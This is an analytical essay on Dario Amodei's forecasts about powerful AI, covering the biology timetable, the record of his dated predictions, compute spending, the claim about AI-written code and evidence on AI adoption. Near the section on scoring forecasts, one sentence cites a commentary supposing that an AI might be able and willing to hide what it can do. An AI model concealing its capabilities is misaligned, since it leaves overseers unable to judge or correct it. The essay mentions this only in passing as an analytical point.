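Amodei expects biology and medicine to make 50 to 100 years of progress in the first 5 to 10 years after powerful AI exists. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". He left this timetable out of the keynote.

Amodei claims that perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that talent matters more than luck. Many come later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR, a part of bacteria's immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Most of these discoveries don't depend on each other, so many researchers could pursue them at once. Amodei concludes that a large supply of brilliant AI biologists could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

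Amodei doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year. Cells grow at their own pace, and animal experiments take months and have to be repeated because researchers can't deduce the results in advance. He thinks more intelligence will gradually make it possible to get around such limits, for example by developing laboratory models that replace some work on animals.

Clinical trials are the most obvious obstacle. Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and the statistics support him. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual significance level, a simple trial needs about 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the drug's benefit divided by the natural variation between patients. A trial of a weak drug with d = 0.1 needs 1,600 patients per group, while a trial of a strong one with d = 0.5 needs 64. Even with a strong drug, doctors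 still have to wait for the benefit and any harm to appear. Amodei cites the Covid vaccines, which won approval in nine months, as an example of what is possible, and he assumes about a year per drug in his timetable.

A trial that began in September 2026 gives a first check on that assumption. Insilico Medicine used AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs, and says it took only about 18 months to get from a biological target to a candidate drug. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) announced the start of Phase 3, the large final stage of testing. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if things go well, so this last stage would take at least twice as long as the AI-assisted search for the drug.

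At that pace, ten years allow only two or three rounds of testing in sequence, whereas Amodei's one-year trials would allow ten. AI has sped up the early part of drug development but hasn't yet done much to speed up the final stages. This isn't a fair test of his whole prediction, because the prediction starts from the arrival of powerful AI, which might design drugs that work much better.

Amodei's recent statements are more careful than the slogan. According to Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*, he said in November 2026 that scientists were using Claude to research protein folding, drug design and cancer genetics in a fraction of the time it once took, but that "all we have are early results". The process also continues after approval. He reminded Patel that polio persists in remote places decades after scientists developed a vaccine.

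### "Yes-men on servers"

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, predicted in *The Einstein AI Model* (2025) that current methods would produce a country of "yes-men on servers". Wolf had been an excellent student but a mediocre researcher, and concluded that the two roles need different talents. A good student answers questions that already have answers, while a great scientist asks questions nobody else has thought of, often ones that challenge what everyone believes. Wolf argued that training models on existing knowledge and scoring them on exams rewards the student's talent.

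Amodei's CRISPR example partly answers Wolf. The relevant facts were in print for decades, so someone who had read everything and was good at making connections might have seen their use much earlier. Wolf could reply that seeing it required asking what a bacterial immune system might be good for, and that models don't generate that kind of question.

The mathematics of 2026 weakens Wolf's objection but doesn't remove it. A machine that only repeated accepted knowledge couldn't have settled problems that had stumped experts for decades. Claude's August result also answered a question nobody had asked it, since it was trying to prove something else. But the famous results all answer questions that people had asked, some more than a century ago. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, has said that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof should require new mathematics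 or a new connection between fields. Williams notes that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to tell how useful its ideas will be elsewhere.

### Why nobody is buying $5 trillion of geniuses

Patel suspected that Amodei had something less impressive in mind than a real country of human geniuses. Patel said he would happily spend $5 trillion on compute to run a real one, and Anthropic was buying far less than that. If banks and drug companies were slow to hire them, he argued, the geniuses could start their own companies, and if clinical trials held those up, they could work on better AI.

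Amodei replied that the danger is in the timing. Data centers take a year or two to build, so a company has to order them before it knows what it will earn. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If it grew tenfold each year, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027 and could pay for $1 trillion of compute a year. If the company ordered that much compute and revenue grew only fivefold each year, revenue would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the bill, and the company would go bankrupt. Amodei expects the industry to reach about 300 gigawatts by 2029, at $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt. The total would be $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year, close to what Patel thought a believer should spend.

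This explains well why one company might hold back while its chief executive sincerely expects the geniuses to arrive. It answers Patel's point about what they would be worth less well. The cluster in the earlier example would need about 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and some 40 megawatts, which at Amodei's prices costs $400 to 600 million a year. That is less than $1,000 a year for each of the 720,000 copies, or less than $10,000 for a model ten times the size. Anyone who could hire a Nobel-level scientist at that price would hire as many as possible, and wouldn't need to wait for slow customers.

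The most likely explanation is that one copy isn't equivalent to one genius. Understanding AI reported that OpenAI spent millions on the Navier-Stokes problem. At the costs above, each million dollars would pay for between 14,000 and 140,000 copies for the 88 hours the agents worked. If a single discovery of that quality takes tens of thousands of copies or more, a data center with millions of copies contains perhaps a few hundred geniuses. Amodei told Patel that if a country of geniuses existed, everyone in Washington would know about it, and that "we don't have that now".

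## Amodei's earlier and later forecasts compared

In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that the country of geniuses did not exist yet, but that he had a hunch it would within one to three years. Six days later, in New Delhi, he spoke of "a small number of years". He has made similar forecasts since at least 2023, and some of their deadlines have passed.

### Forecasts from 2023 to 2026

In August 2023 Patel asked Amodei when AI would reach something like human level. Amodei said it depended on the threshold. He said a model that seems like "a generally well educated human" for an hour's conversation could arrive in two or three years. AI that takes over most AI research, or seriously changes the economy, might come at various times after that.

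In October 2024, Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but could also take much longer. His dates soon became firmer. At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2025, he said AI "better than almost all humans at almost everything" might come after 2027, but not long after, Windows Central reported. Later that month, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* called 2026–2027 the most likely time for AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things. In February, after the Paris summit, Anthropic said the country of geniuses would arrive "possibly" in 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly" by 2030.

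Two forecasts made four days apart in March 2025 disagree. On 6 March, Anthropic (2025) sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. In its public summary, Anthropic expected powerful AI in "late 2026 or early 2027" and attributed this forecast to Amodei's essay, which had given 2026 only as the earliest date. On 10 March, according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei gave two, three or "maybe four years", which extends to March 2029, with 70 or 80% confidence.

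In January 2026, the moderator of a Davos debate reminded Amodei that he had promised Nobel-level AI by 2026 or 2027. He replied that he didn't think this would turn out to be "that far off", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. The same month, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei saw a "decent chance" of powerful AI in one to two years and a "very strong chance" in the next few.

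| Date | What Amodei or Anthropic forecast | When | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | AI seems like a well-educated person for an hour | Possibly in 2–3 years | Correct, in Patel's judgement |
| October 2024 | Powerful AI | As early as 2026, possibly much later | Not here, but no deadline missed |
| January 2025 (Davos) | AI beats almost all humans at almost everything | Not much later than 2027 | Open |
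| January 2025 (essay) | AI is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | Most likely 2026–2027 | Open until the end of 2027 |
| February 2025 (Paris) | Country of geniuses | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 | Open |
| 6 March 2025 (White House) | AI matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Not met, with a few months left |
| 10 March 2025 | AI is as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields | 2–4 years, with 70–80% confidence | Open |
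| 10 March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | 3–6 months | Roughly true at Anthropic, perhaps late |
| 10 March 2025 | AI writes essentially all code | Possibly in 12 months | Missed, though true of some engineers |
| January 2026 (Davos) | AI does most or all of a software engineer's work | Possibly in 6–12 months | Not met, open until late January 2027 |
| January 2026 (essay) | Powerful AI | Decent chance in 1–2 years, very strong chance in the next few | Open |
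| 13 February 2026 | Country of geniuses | About even odds within 1–3 years, 90% within ten | Open |
| 13 February 2026 | AI earns trillions of dollars in revenue | Before 2030 | Open |
| 19 February 2026 (New Delhi) | AI surpasses most humans at most things | "A small number of years" | True on the loosest reading, otherwise open |

Only the 2023 forecast has clearly come true. Most of the others are still unresolved, so Amodei's record is too short to show whether his confidence is justified.

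### Thresholds that only look alike

"Almost all humans at almost all things" is a far higher standard than "most humans" at "most things", though the phrases sound similar. If skill at a task follows a bell curve, a model surpasses most people once it passes the middle. It has to be 2.3 standard deviations above the middle to surpass 99% of people, and 5.2 above to surpass all but one in ten million, a rough stand-in for Nobel level.

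How long AI takes to cover that distance depends on how wide the human range is. Some writers on AI used to place the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side on a scale of intelligence, which implied that a model would pass from one to the other very quickly. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that the range had turned out to be broad and that models entered it at different times for different skills, which he would not have expected ten years earlier. In 2026, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis while the best agents were still failing most freelance projects, which supports his view.

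If the range is broad, Amodei's thresholds could be years apart, and he shouldn't treat them as interchangeable. In the DeepSeek essay, though, he used "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" and "countries of geniuses in a datacenter" for what seems to be the same event. The White House summary also changed the definition. It kept the intellect, computer skills, independence and control of laboratory equipment from his essay but left out the millions of copies and their speed, so a single slow system could meet the summary's definition.

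The forecast that came true set a low threshold, and meeting it did not guarantee wider abilities. In 2026 Patel agreed that Amodei had been right about the hour's conversation but was unsatisfied, because he had assumed that such a system could also automate large parts of white-collar work. Amodei had warned him in 2023 that it might not. He said then that to speed up AI research he would need something that could help the thousand best experts, and that a system better than the average person at every task might not be good enough. The same reasoning applies to his New Delhi claim, which uses surpassing most humans as its threshold.

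### Retreat, repetition or advance

Taken literally, the New Delhi forecast is weaker than the one Amodei had made six days earlier. The threshold is lower, and "a small number of years", if that means two to five, ends in early 2031 instead of early 2029. But AI that meets his full definition of a country of geniuses would also surpass most people at most things, so the New Delhi threshold is at least as likely as the earlier one to be reached by any given date. The keynote therefore repeated the earlier forecast in vaguer and safer terms.

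Over a longer period, his dates did move. His earlier forecast of "most likely" in 2026–2027 implies a better than even chance by the end of 2027. In February 2026 he gave roughly even odds to "one to two, maybe more like one to three" years, which end in February 2028 and February 2029. His date had therefore moved later by between six weeks and thirteen months in slightly more than a year. The forecast hardly slipped if one uses his two-year figure, but with the three-year figure it slipped by about a year in a year, and a forecast that kept doing so would never come true.

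His long-range confidence is just as hard to pin down. In his Paris statement he said the geniuses would almost certainly arrive by 2030, but a year later he told Patel he was 90% sure they would arrive within ten years, so by early 2036. He attributed half of the remaining 10% to upheavals such as a war over Taiwan and half to tasks whose results are hard to check. The retreat may be smaller than it looks, because he introduced the ten-year claim as the weaker of two he could make. Later in the conversation he put it at "99%, 95%" and spoke of "very high conviction" about the next few years. The chance of being wrong is ten times higher at 90% than at 99%, so his percentages are best read as rough signs of how strongly he feels.

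Amodei also told Patel that progress since 2023 had matched his expectations, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is small for a ten-year forecast, but it is about as long as a forecast of one to three years.

### Why "a small number of years" is hard to score

In August 2023, Amodei listed several thresholds, including the point at which AI "can do what the average human does" in the economy, and said he suspected that all of them would be reached "within a few years". Two and a half years later, he told the summit in New Delhi that a similar threshold was a small number of years away. He gave no year by which either forecast would count as wrong. A critic could therefore say that the first has already failed, while a supporter could answer that "a few years" may mean four or five, which have not yet passed.

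Forecasters often grade themselves with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Assuming Amodei was 75% confident in March 2025, he will score 0.06 if Nobel-level AI arrives by March 2029 and 0.56 if it doesn't. An even-odds forecast, like his hunch from February 2026, scores 0.25 either way, so it can't count for or against him by itself. It can only be judged as one of many such forecasts, about half of which should come true. Nobody can score his New Delhi claim, because he gave neither a probability nor a date.

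Amodei thinks a country of geniuses would be obvious to everyone in Washington. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, raises two exceptions: a company might keep its geniuses secret, or the AI might be able and willing to hide what it can do. The New Delhi threshold is easy to miss even without secrecy, because models passed it on short written tasks without any public event to mark it, and they may pass it on longer ones in the same way.

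In November 2026, Amodei said AI had so far produced only "early results" in medicine. He gave no new date, so the remark doesn't help in scoring his forecasts.

### The prediction about code

His forecast about programming is much easier to check, because it included a number and a deadline. On 10 March 2025, when the president of the Council on Foreign Relations asked him how AI would affect jobs, Amodei said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, or between June and September 2025. In twelve months, he said, it might be writing "essentially all" of it. He did not specify whose code he meant. He said programmers would still have to decide what an app is for, how it fits with other people's code and whether the design is secure.

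Eleven months later Amodei told Patel that the prediction had come true "at least at some places", namely at Anthropic and for many people who use its models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also reported in January 2026 that AI did 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. Anthropic's own figure for May 2026, eight months after the deadline, was "more than 80%" of the code it added. Both statements can be true, but people write twice as large a share of the code at 80% as at 90%. Google DeepMind reported a figure of 91.3% of its code changes in September 2026, a year after the deadline.

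The forecast therefore came roughly true at leading AI companies, though perhaps late. If it referred to all code, it was almost certainly wrong. Anthropic builds its own coding agent and uses it heavily, yet it reported only "more than 80%" in May 2026, so the world as a whole can't have reached 90% the previous September.

Amodei also misdated the forecast, probably innocently, in a way that made it look slightly better. He told Patel that he had made it "eight or nine months ago", when it had been eleven. Counting from his date would move the deadline from September to as late as December 2025.

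Patel thought the share of lines was the wrong measure. He pointed out that compilers already write all the lines of software in a sense, because they turn what a programmer types into instructions a computer runs. He also asked where all the new software was if programmers had become so much more productive.

Amodei agreed with him about the measure and called 90% of lines "a very weak criterion". He described a series of stages. AI first writes 90% of the lines of code, then all of them. Next it does 90% of an engineer's whole job, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos, and then 100% of today's tasks. In the last stage, demand for software engineers falls by 90%. Amodei said people had mistaken his prediction of the first stage for a prediction of the last.

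The 2025 transcript mostly supports Amodei, since he said that programmers would still be necessary. But he was answering a question about jobs, and he added that AI would eventually take over the "little islands" of work left to people. Two months later he warned of heavy losses in entry-level office jobs. His listeners therefore had some reason to think he was talking about jobs as well as lines of code.

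His defence also makes his correct forecast less significant. If the share of lines AI writes is a poor measure of how much of the work it does, predicting that share correctly is weak evidence that he can predict when AI will do the rest.

Amodei has since made a forecast about a much later stage. In Davos in January 2026, he said that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most, maybe all, of what software engineers do from start to finish. Google DeepMind's figures suggest that AI will not reach this milestone by late January 2027, because in September people still had to steer or correct most of the code changes. Three weeks after Davos, Amodei gave Patel an estimate of one or two years for the same milestone, which looks much more achievable by early 2028, the end of that range.

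### Altman, Hassabis and the wider field

Altman's forecast in New Delhi was bolder and more precise than Amodei's. Outlook Business reported that he said early versions of true superintelligence might be a couple of years away, and that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centers than outside them. He added, "We could be wrong, but it bears serious consideration" (Sharma, 2026, *By 2028, Intelligence May Shift to Data Centres*).

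Altman named a year, but there is no agreed way to add up intellectual capacity. Amodei has guessed that the industry might build 100 gigawatts of computing in 2028. The 40-megawatt cluster in the earlier example could run between 72,000 and 720,000 copies of a model, so 100 gigawatts could run between 180 million and 1.8 billion. The world has about eight billion people. For the copies to have more intellectual capacity than all those people, each would have to match between about 4 and 44 of them. A copy works day and night and writes faster than people speak, so the lower figure isn't absurd. But whether the forecast comes true depends on the method chosen to compare a copy with a person.

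Hassabis was more cautious than either of them at the start of 2026. In Davos, a month before New Delhi, he stood by his estimate of a 50% chance that AI would have all human cognitive capabilities by the end of the decade. He expected mathematics and programming to be easier to automate because their results are easy to check. In natural science, researchers may have to test a new compound or a prediction by experiment, which takes longer. He also thought AI might lack one or two ingredients for what he called the highest level of scientific creativity, which is asking the right question or forming a new theory.

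By October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, between late 2028 and late 2029. His earlier date was at most about two years later, but he had given it only even odds rather than saying he expected it. February 2029, the latest date in Amodei's hunch, falls within Hassabis's new range. The year's famous mathematical results don't fully explain Hassabis's shift, because they answered questions people had already asked and so don't resolve his doubt about creativity.

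AI researchers as a group have given much later dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier the 50% date had been 2060. For machines being able to fully automate every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. That is 69 years later for an outcome that sounds almost the same, so wording affects researchers' forecasts at least as much as it affects Amodei's.

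The survey is now a weak guide to the date. The researchers answered before companies began training models to reason with RL, and well before AI's 2026 results in mathematics. Their opinion was also changing quickly, with a 13-year jump in a single year. Two more recent forecasts, Legg's 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028 and the AI Futures Project's, are close to Amodei's or earlier.

### What Amodei gains from his forecasts

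Anthropic raises money from people who expect AI to become extremely valuable soon, so Amodei, its chief executive, benefits when investors believe powerful AI is near. He made his Davos forecast in January 2025, while the company was negotiating a $2 billion investment at a $60 billion valuation, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Chief Says AI Could Surpass 'Almost All Humans At Almost Everything'* (2025). By the time of his New Delhi speech, investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. Amodei is aware of this incentive and wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", or promoting what you have invested in.

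Amodei and Anthropic gave some of their firmest dates when they wanted something from governments. In the White House submission, Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chip exports and an additional 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027. In the DeepSeek essay, Amodei argued for export controls, which are more urgent if the decisive years are 2026 and 2027. In interviews, he is more likely to talk about hunches and admit that he may be wrong. Anthropic's requests were not purely selfish, since it also asked for government testing of AI models, including its own. The New Delhi speech is an exception to the pattern, since he gave no date even though many governments were represented in the audience.

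There is reason to think that he believes what he says. He told Patel that he had given the idea even odds in 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, when the models he studied cost only $1,000 or $10,000 to train. His errors also don't always help him. If the AI Futures Project's estimate is right, AI's contribution to the speed of research has already passed the level he mentioned in February 2026. The group sells no AI models, although its estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's data.

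Anthropic's spending on compute is harder to interpret. In December 2025 Amodei said that some AI companies were taking too much risk with their data centers, and called the timing of such purchases a "real dilemma", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025). He told Patel that Anthropic was spending "somewhat less" than some of its competitors. A critic could conclude that he doesn't believe his own forecasts, though a defender could reply that someone who only wanted to create excitement would have announced the largest data center he could.

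Amodei's restraint is compatible with his forecast, as a round-number example he gave Patel shows. In the example, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute, half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half for research. On these figures, and ignoring the risk of bankruptcy, an extra dollar spent on serving customers pays off if the chance of finding those customers is better than one in three. If half of that dollar goes to research that earns nothing in the short run, the chance has to be better than two in three.

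Amodei gave only about even odds that the geniuses would arrive within his range of one to three years, and he thought that the trillions in revenue might follow one, two or even five years later. Suppose there is an even chance that the geniuses arrive before the new data center opens, and an even chance that customers then pay quickly enough. The chance of both is one in four, which is too low on either calculation. The risk of bankruptcy strengthens the case for caution. Someone with his stated beliefs would therefore buy less compute than his forecast seems to require. Someone who privately expected the geniuses in 2035 would do the same, so Amodei's caution can't show whether he is sincere.

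Patel similarly said that Amodei's view was compatible with expecting AI not to generate trillions of dollars for another ten years. Amodei disagreed, saying he found it hard to imagine that AI revenue would not reach trillions of dollars before 2030. In the slowest scenario he considered plausible, the geniuses arrive in 2028, when revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue reaches the trillions two years later. Companies publish their revenue, so this forecast will be much easier to check than the one about the geniuses.

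## Why use in the economy lags behind what models can do

Businesses use AI for much less of their work than one might expect if it is only a few years from surpassing most people. Rahul Matthan raised this with Amodei at the summit. He recalled the prediction of a country of geniuses and said that Amodei seemed to "walk that back a bit" on Patel's podcast by saying that society would take a long time to feel the effects.

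Amodei answered that there is a "duality" between what the technology can do and the time it takes to spread, according to Digital Watch's transcript. He thought AI could have a much greater economic effect than it was having, even if progress stopped that day. Companies take time to adopt it, and he expected the developing world to take longer. This was consistent with what he had told Patel, that AI would spread much faster than earlier technologies but "not infinitely fast".

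### Two exponentials

Amodei described two fast exponentials to Patel. One is the capability of the models, and the other, which follows it, is their diffusion, or spread into actual use. He gave no equation, but the simplest version of his model is a delay. Suppose the value of the work that models could do grows by a factor g every year, and companies use only what was possible L years ago. Then:

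actual use = potential use / g^L

If the value AI could provide grows tenfold a year, companies that are one year behind get a tenth of it, and companies that are two years behind get a hundredth. If progress stopped, use would keep growing for the length of the lag until it caught up, which is Amodei's point about freezing the technology. The gap can also widen because progress speeds up. If growth goes from threefold to tenfold a year, a company that stays one year behind goes from using a third of the potential value to a tenth.

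Use lags because large companies have to complete many steps to adopt a new AI product. Lawyers have to review it, and security and compliance staff have to approve it. Executives who don't follow AI closely have to decide that it is worth $50 million, in Amodei's example, then explain the decision to people two levels below them and plan how to introduce the product to 3,000 developers. Someone also has to change security permissions, rewrite old software that checks code before release, and get staff to work differently. Start-ups and individual programmers avoid most of these steps, so they adopt new products many months earlier.

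The delay isn't fixed, however. Amodei said that many companies found Claude Code so productive that they took shortcuts in their usual procurement process and moved much faster than when Anthropic had tried to sell them its API. A better product can therefore shorten the delay as well as raise the potential, which makes the two exponentials, in capability and adoption, hard to separate.

### Anthropic's revenue

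Amodei's main evidence for fast adoption is his own company's revenue. It rose from zero to about $100 million a year in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. He guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026.

These are run rates, which extend a recent period's revenue over a whole year. The run rate reached $47 billion in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and about $81 billion on 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A fast-growing company's run rate is far higher than the revenue it has already earned, but Anthropic's actual revenue also grew, from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026).

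Anthropic's revenue growth did slow in the third quarter. Second-quarter revenue was more than double the first quarter's $4.73 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). Third-quarter revenue rose only 45%, to $16.8 billion, according to Wheatley's *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45%* (2026). But growth of 45% a quarter is still more than fourfold a year. If it continued to the end of December, the run rate would pass $100 billion and Anthropic would have grown tenfold for another year. The company warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (2026).

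Revenue can grow this fast without AI spreading very widely. Nolan reports that five customers accounted for about a quarter (roughly $8 billion) of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The $81 billion total is also small compared with the value of the work that AI might do. Patel put the world's wages at more than $50 trillion a year, so the total is less than 0.2% of that.

### Businesses and their staff

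Surveys show AI use spreading much more slowly. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), although the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%.

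None of these surveys measures how much work AI does. A company that drafts one advertisement with a chatbot and a company that runs hundreds of agents both count as users. Heavy users can therefore multiply their spending while the share of businesses using AI barely changes, which probably helps explain why Anthropic's revenue and the surveys look so different. The McKinsey figure is harder to explain this way, because companies that spend much more on AI should eventually notice an effect on profit.

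Even after a company approves a tool, its staff don't all start using it. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers during the first four months of 2026. Among engineers who were free to try GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent, use spread mainly through colleagues. An engineer's odds of trying it in a given week were 216% higher if more than a quarter of the engineers under the same senior manager had recently used it. This would raise a 2% chance to about 6%. If the engineer's direct manager used it, the odds were 82% higher. Some of this may reflect how useful the agent was to the whole group, since colleagues tend to do similar work.

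Engineers who adopted Copilot CLI or Claude Code merged about 24% more code changes than they otherwise would have, and the gain lasted throughout the study. Murphy-Hill and colleagues caution that the number of merged changes isn't the same as the value they deliver.

### METR's trials with programmers

The best-known evidence that people misjudge AI's benefits is a randomised trial by METR, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large, mature open-source projects. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code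 editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts had predicted even larger savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed to it. They also warned against generalising from the result. These developers knew their code extremely well, and the projects had strict quality standards, so AI had less to offer them than it would a newcomer. The sample was also small, and the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% slower.

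METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, METR (2026) reported in February, but both confidence intervals included no effect. By then many developers didn't want to work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most, and METR thinks its estimates of the time saved are probably too low. The developers' reluctance suggests that AI had become more useful to them, but the first trial gives reason to doubt their own estimates of how much.

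METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot with a different design. All participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot doesn't show how much either model helps compared with none.

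The 2025 result is therefore out of date as an estimate of AI's effect on programmers, but it is still a strong warning about self-reports. Studies also disagree because they measure different things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes in the research on coding assistants, and a single study typically used five of them. They conclude that the assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting.

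### More code than software

Patel had asked where all the new software was if programmers were so much more productive. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines this question with data on more than 100,000 developers. With successive generations of AI tools, ending with autonomous agents, the number of changes developers saved to their code rose by 180%, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. App stores received moderately more new apps, but people's total use of apps didn't increase.

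Demirer and colleagues attribute the shortfall to steps that people still do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If coding (C) and the human steps (H) matter equally, an assumption made here only for illustration, this elasticity gives:

output = (½·C^(−3) + ½·H^(−3))^(−1/3)

Both inputs start at 1. Raising coding (C) by 180%, to 2.8, raises output by 24%. Even unlimited coding would raise output by only 26%, because the human steps haven't changed. This is a stricter limit than Amdahl's law, which would allow output to double. Code review appears to be one of these human steps, since Chen and Stratton found that it slows down when agents write the code.

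The study misses software that companies write for their own use, which never appears in an app store. But the study still helps explain how Anthropic could sell so much AI for programming while most companies saw little change in their profits.

### Patel's objection

Patel called diffusion "cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do something. He argued that companies hire people all the time because they are useful, even though new employees are slow to hire and train. In his view, AI should be easier to take on because it reads quickly and an employer can copy it. If companies still prefer people, the most likely reason is that the models lack abilities people have.

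Amodei replied that diffusion is real and isn't only a matter of the models' limitations. His example was Claude Code, which is very easy to set up. A developer at a large company has no technical reason to start using it later than one at a start-up, but usually does. This is a good argument because the product is the same in both places, so a missing ability can't easily explain the difference. The argument isn't conclusive, since a large company's code may be older and harder for a model to work with, as it was in METR's first trial. It also explains only a delay of months, whereas Patel wanted to know why AI had not taken over whole jobs.

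For those jobs, the evidence favours Patel. Epoch AI faced no legal or purchasing delays when it tested models on its own work, and Hong still found none that met the employee standard. Amodei conceded part of the point, telling Patel that models have to become more reliable at using a computer and that this was one of the things "actually blocking deployment". He also said he didn't believe that "we're basically at AGI".

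Programming fits Amodei's account best. The models are good at it, companies are buying quickly, and much of the remaining delay comes from people and procedures. In most other office work, companies would have reason to hold back from using the models even if procedures didn't slow them down.

### Claude in India

India shows both kinds of delay. Amodei told Matthan that use of Claude and Claude Code there had doubled in four months, and that a substantially higher share of it went to programming and mathematics than in most other countries. At that rate, use would grow eightfold in a year. This is slightly slower than the tenfold growth in Anthropic's revenue, so it doesn't show that India was catching up with the rest of the world. India accounted for about 5.8% of Claude's use but has about 17% of the world's people, so its use per person was roughly a third of the global average.

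Programmers who work in English can use Claude as easily in Bengaluru as in San Francisco. But many farmers speak one of India's less common regional languages, in which the models perform worse because they have trained on less text. Anthropic has been working with people in India to collect more data, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, released that week, was better at ten Indian languages. Amodei said the models were "not all the way there yet" and that he wanted them to be as good in the rarest of these languages as in English. Use among these farmers lags partly because the models don't yet work well enough in their languages, so faster procurement alone wouldn't solve the problem.

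### Nilekani's diffusion pathways

Nandan Nilekani has more experience than Amodei in getting technology to people who don't work in offices. Aadhaar, the identity system he designed, covers 1.4 billion people, and India's payment system UPI handles 20 billion transactions a month. He told the summit that diffusion is "both an art and a science" and depends on institutions, trust and negotiation as much as on technology. He would start with a user, such as a farmer who needs to earn more, rather than with a model.

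His main example was a system that gives farmers advice. His team worked with the state of Maharashtra on the first version, called Mahavistar, and took nine months to make it work safely at scale. A version for Ethiopia, which used the lessons from Maharashtra, took three months. A third version, for animal husbandry, took three weeks with the dairy cooperative Amul. (Digital Watch's machine-written summary at one point gives the three weeks to Ethiopia.)

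If other projects go the same way, L could shrink quickly where Amodei expects it to be longest. But three projects are a small sample, and experience may not be the only reason the work got faster. AI models were improving too, and Nilekani said that the prime minister was very keen on the livestock version, which must have helped with the negotiations. The times also measure only how long the teams took to get a system running, not how many farmers use it or whether those farmers earn more.

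Nilekani wants to package such lessons as "diffusion pathways". Each pathway is a playbook for reaching a particular goal, covering software, safeguards, access to data and ways of winning over institutions. The day before the conversation, he and his partners launched an initiative to create 100 pathways by 2030. Voice&Data (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, the Gates Foundation and the United Nations Development Programme as members, and Nilekani also mentioned Kenyan partners. He had taken a similar approach to digital identity and payments, and said that about 40 countries now run some version of those systems.

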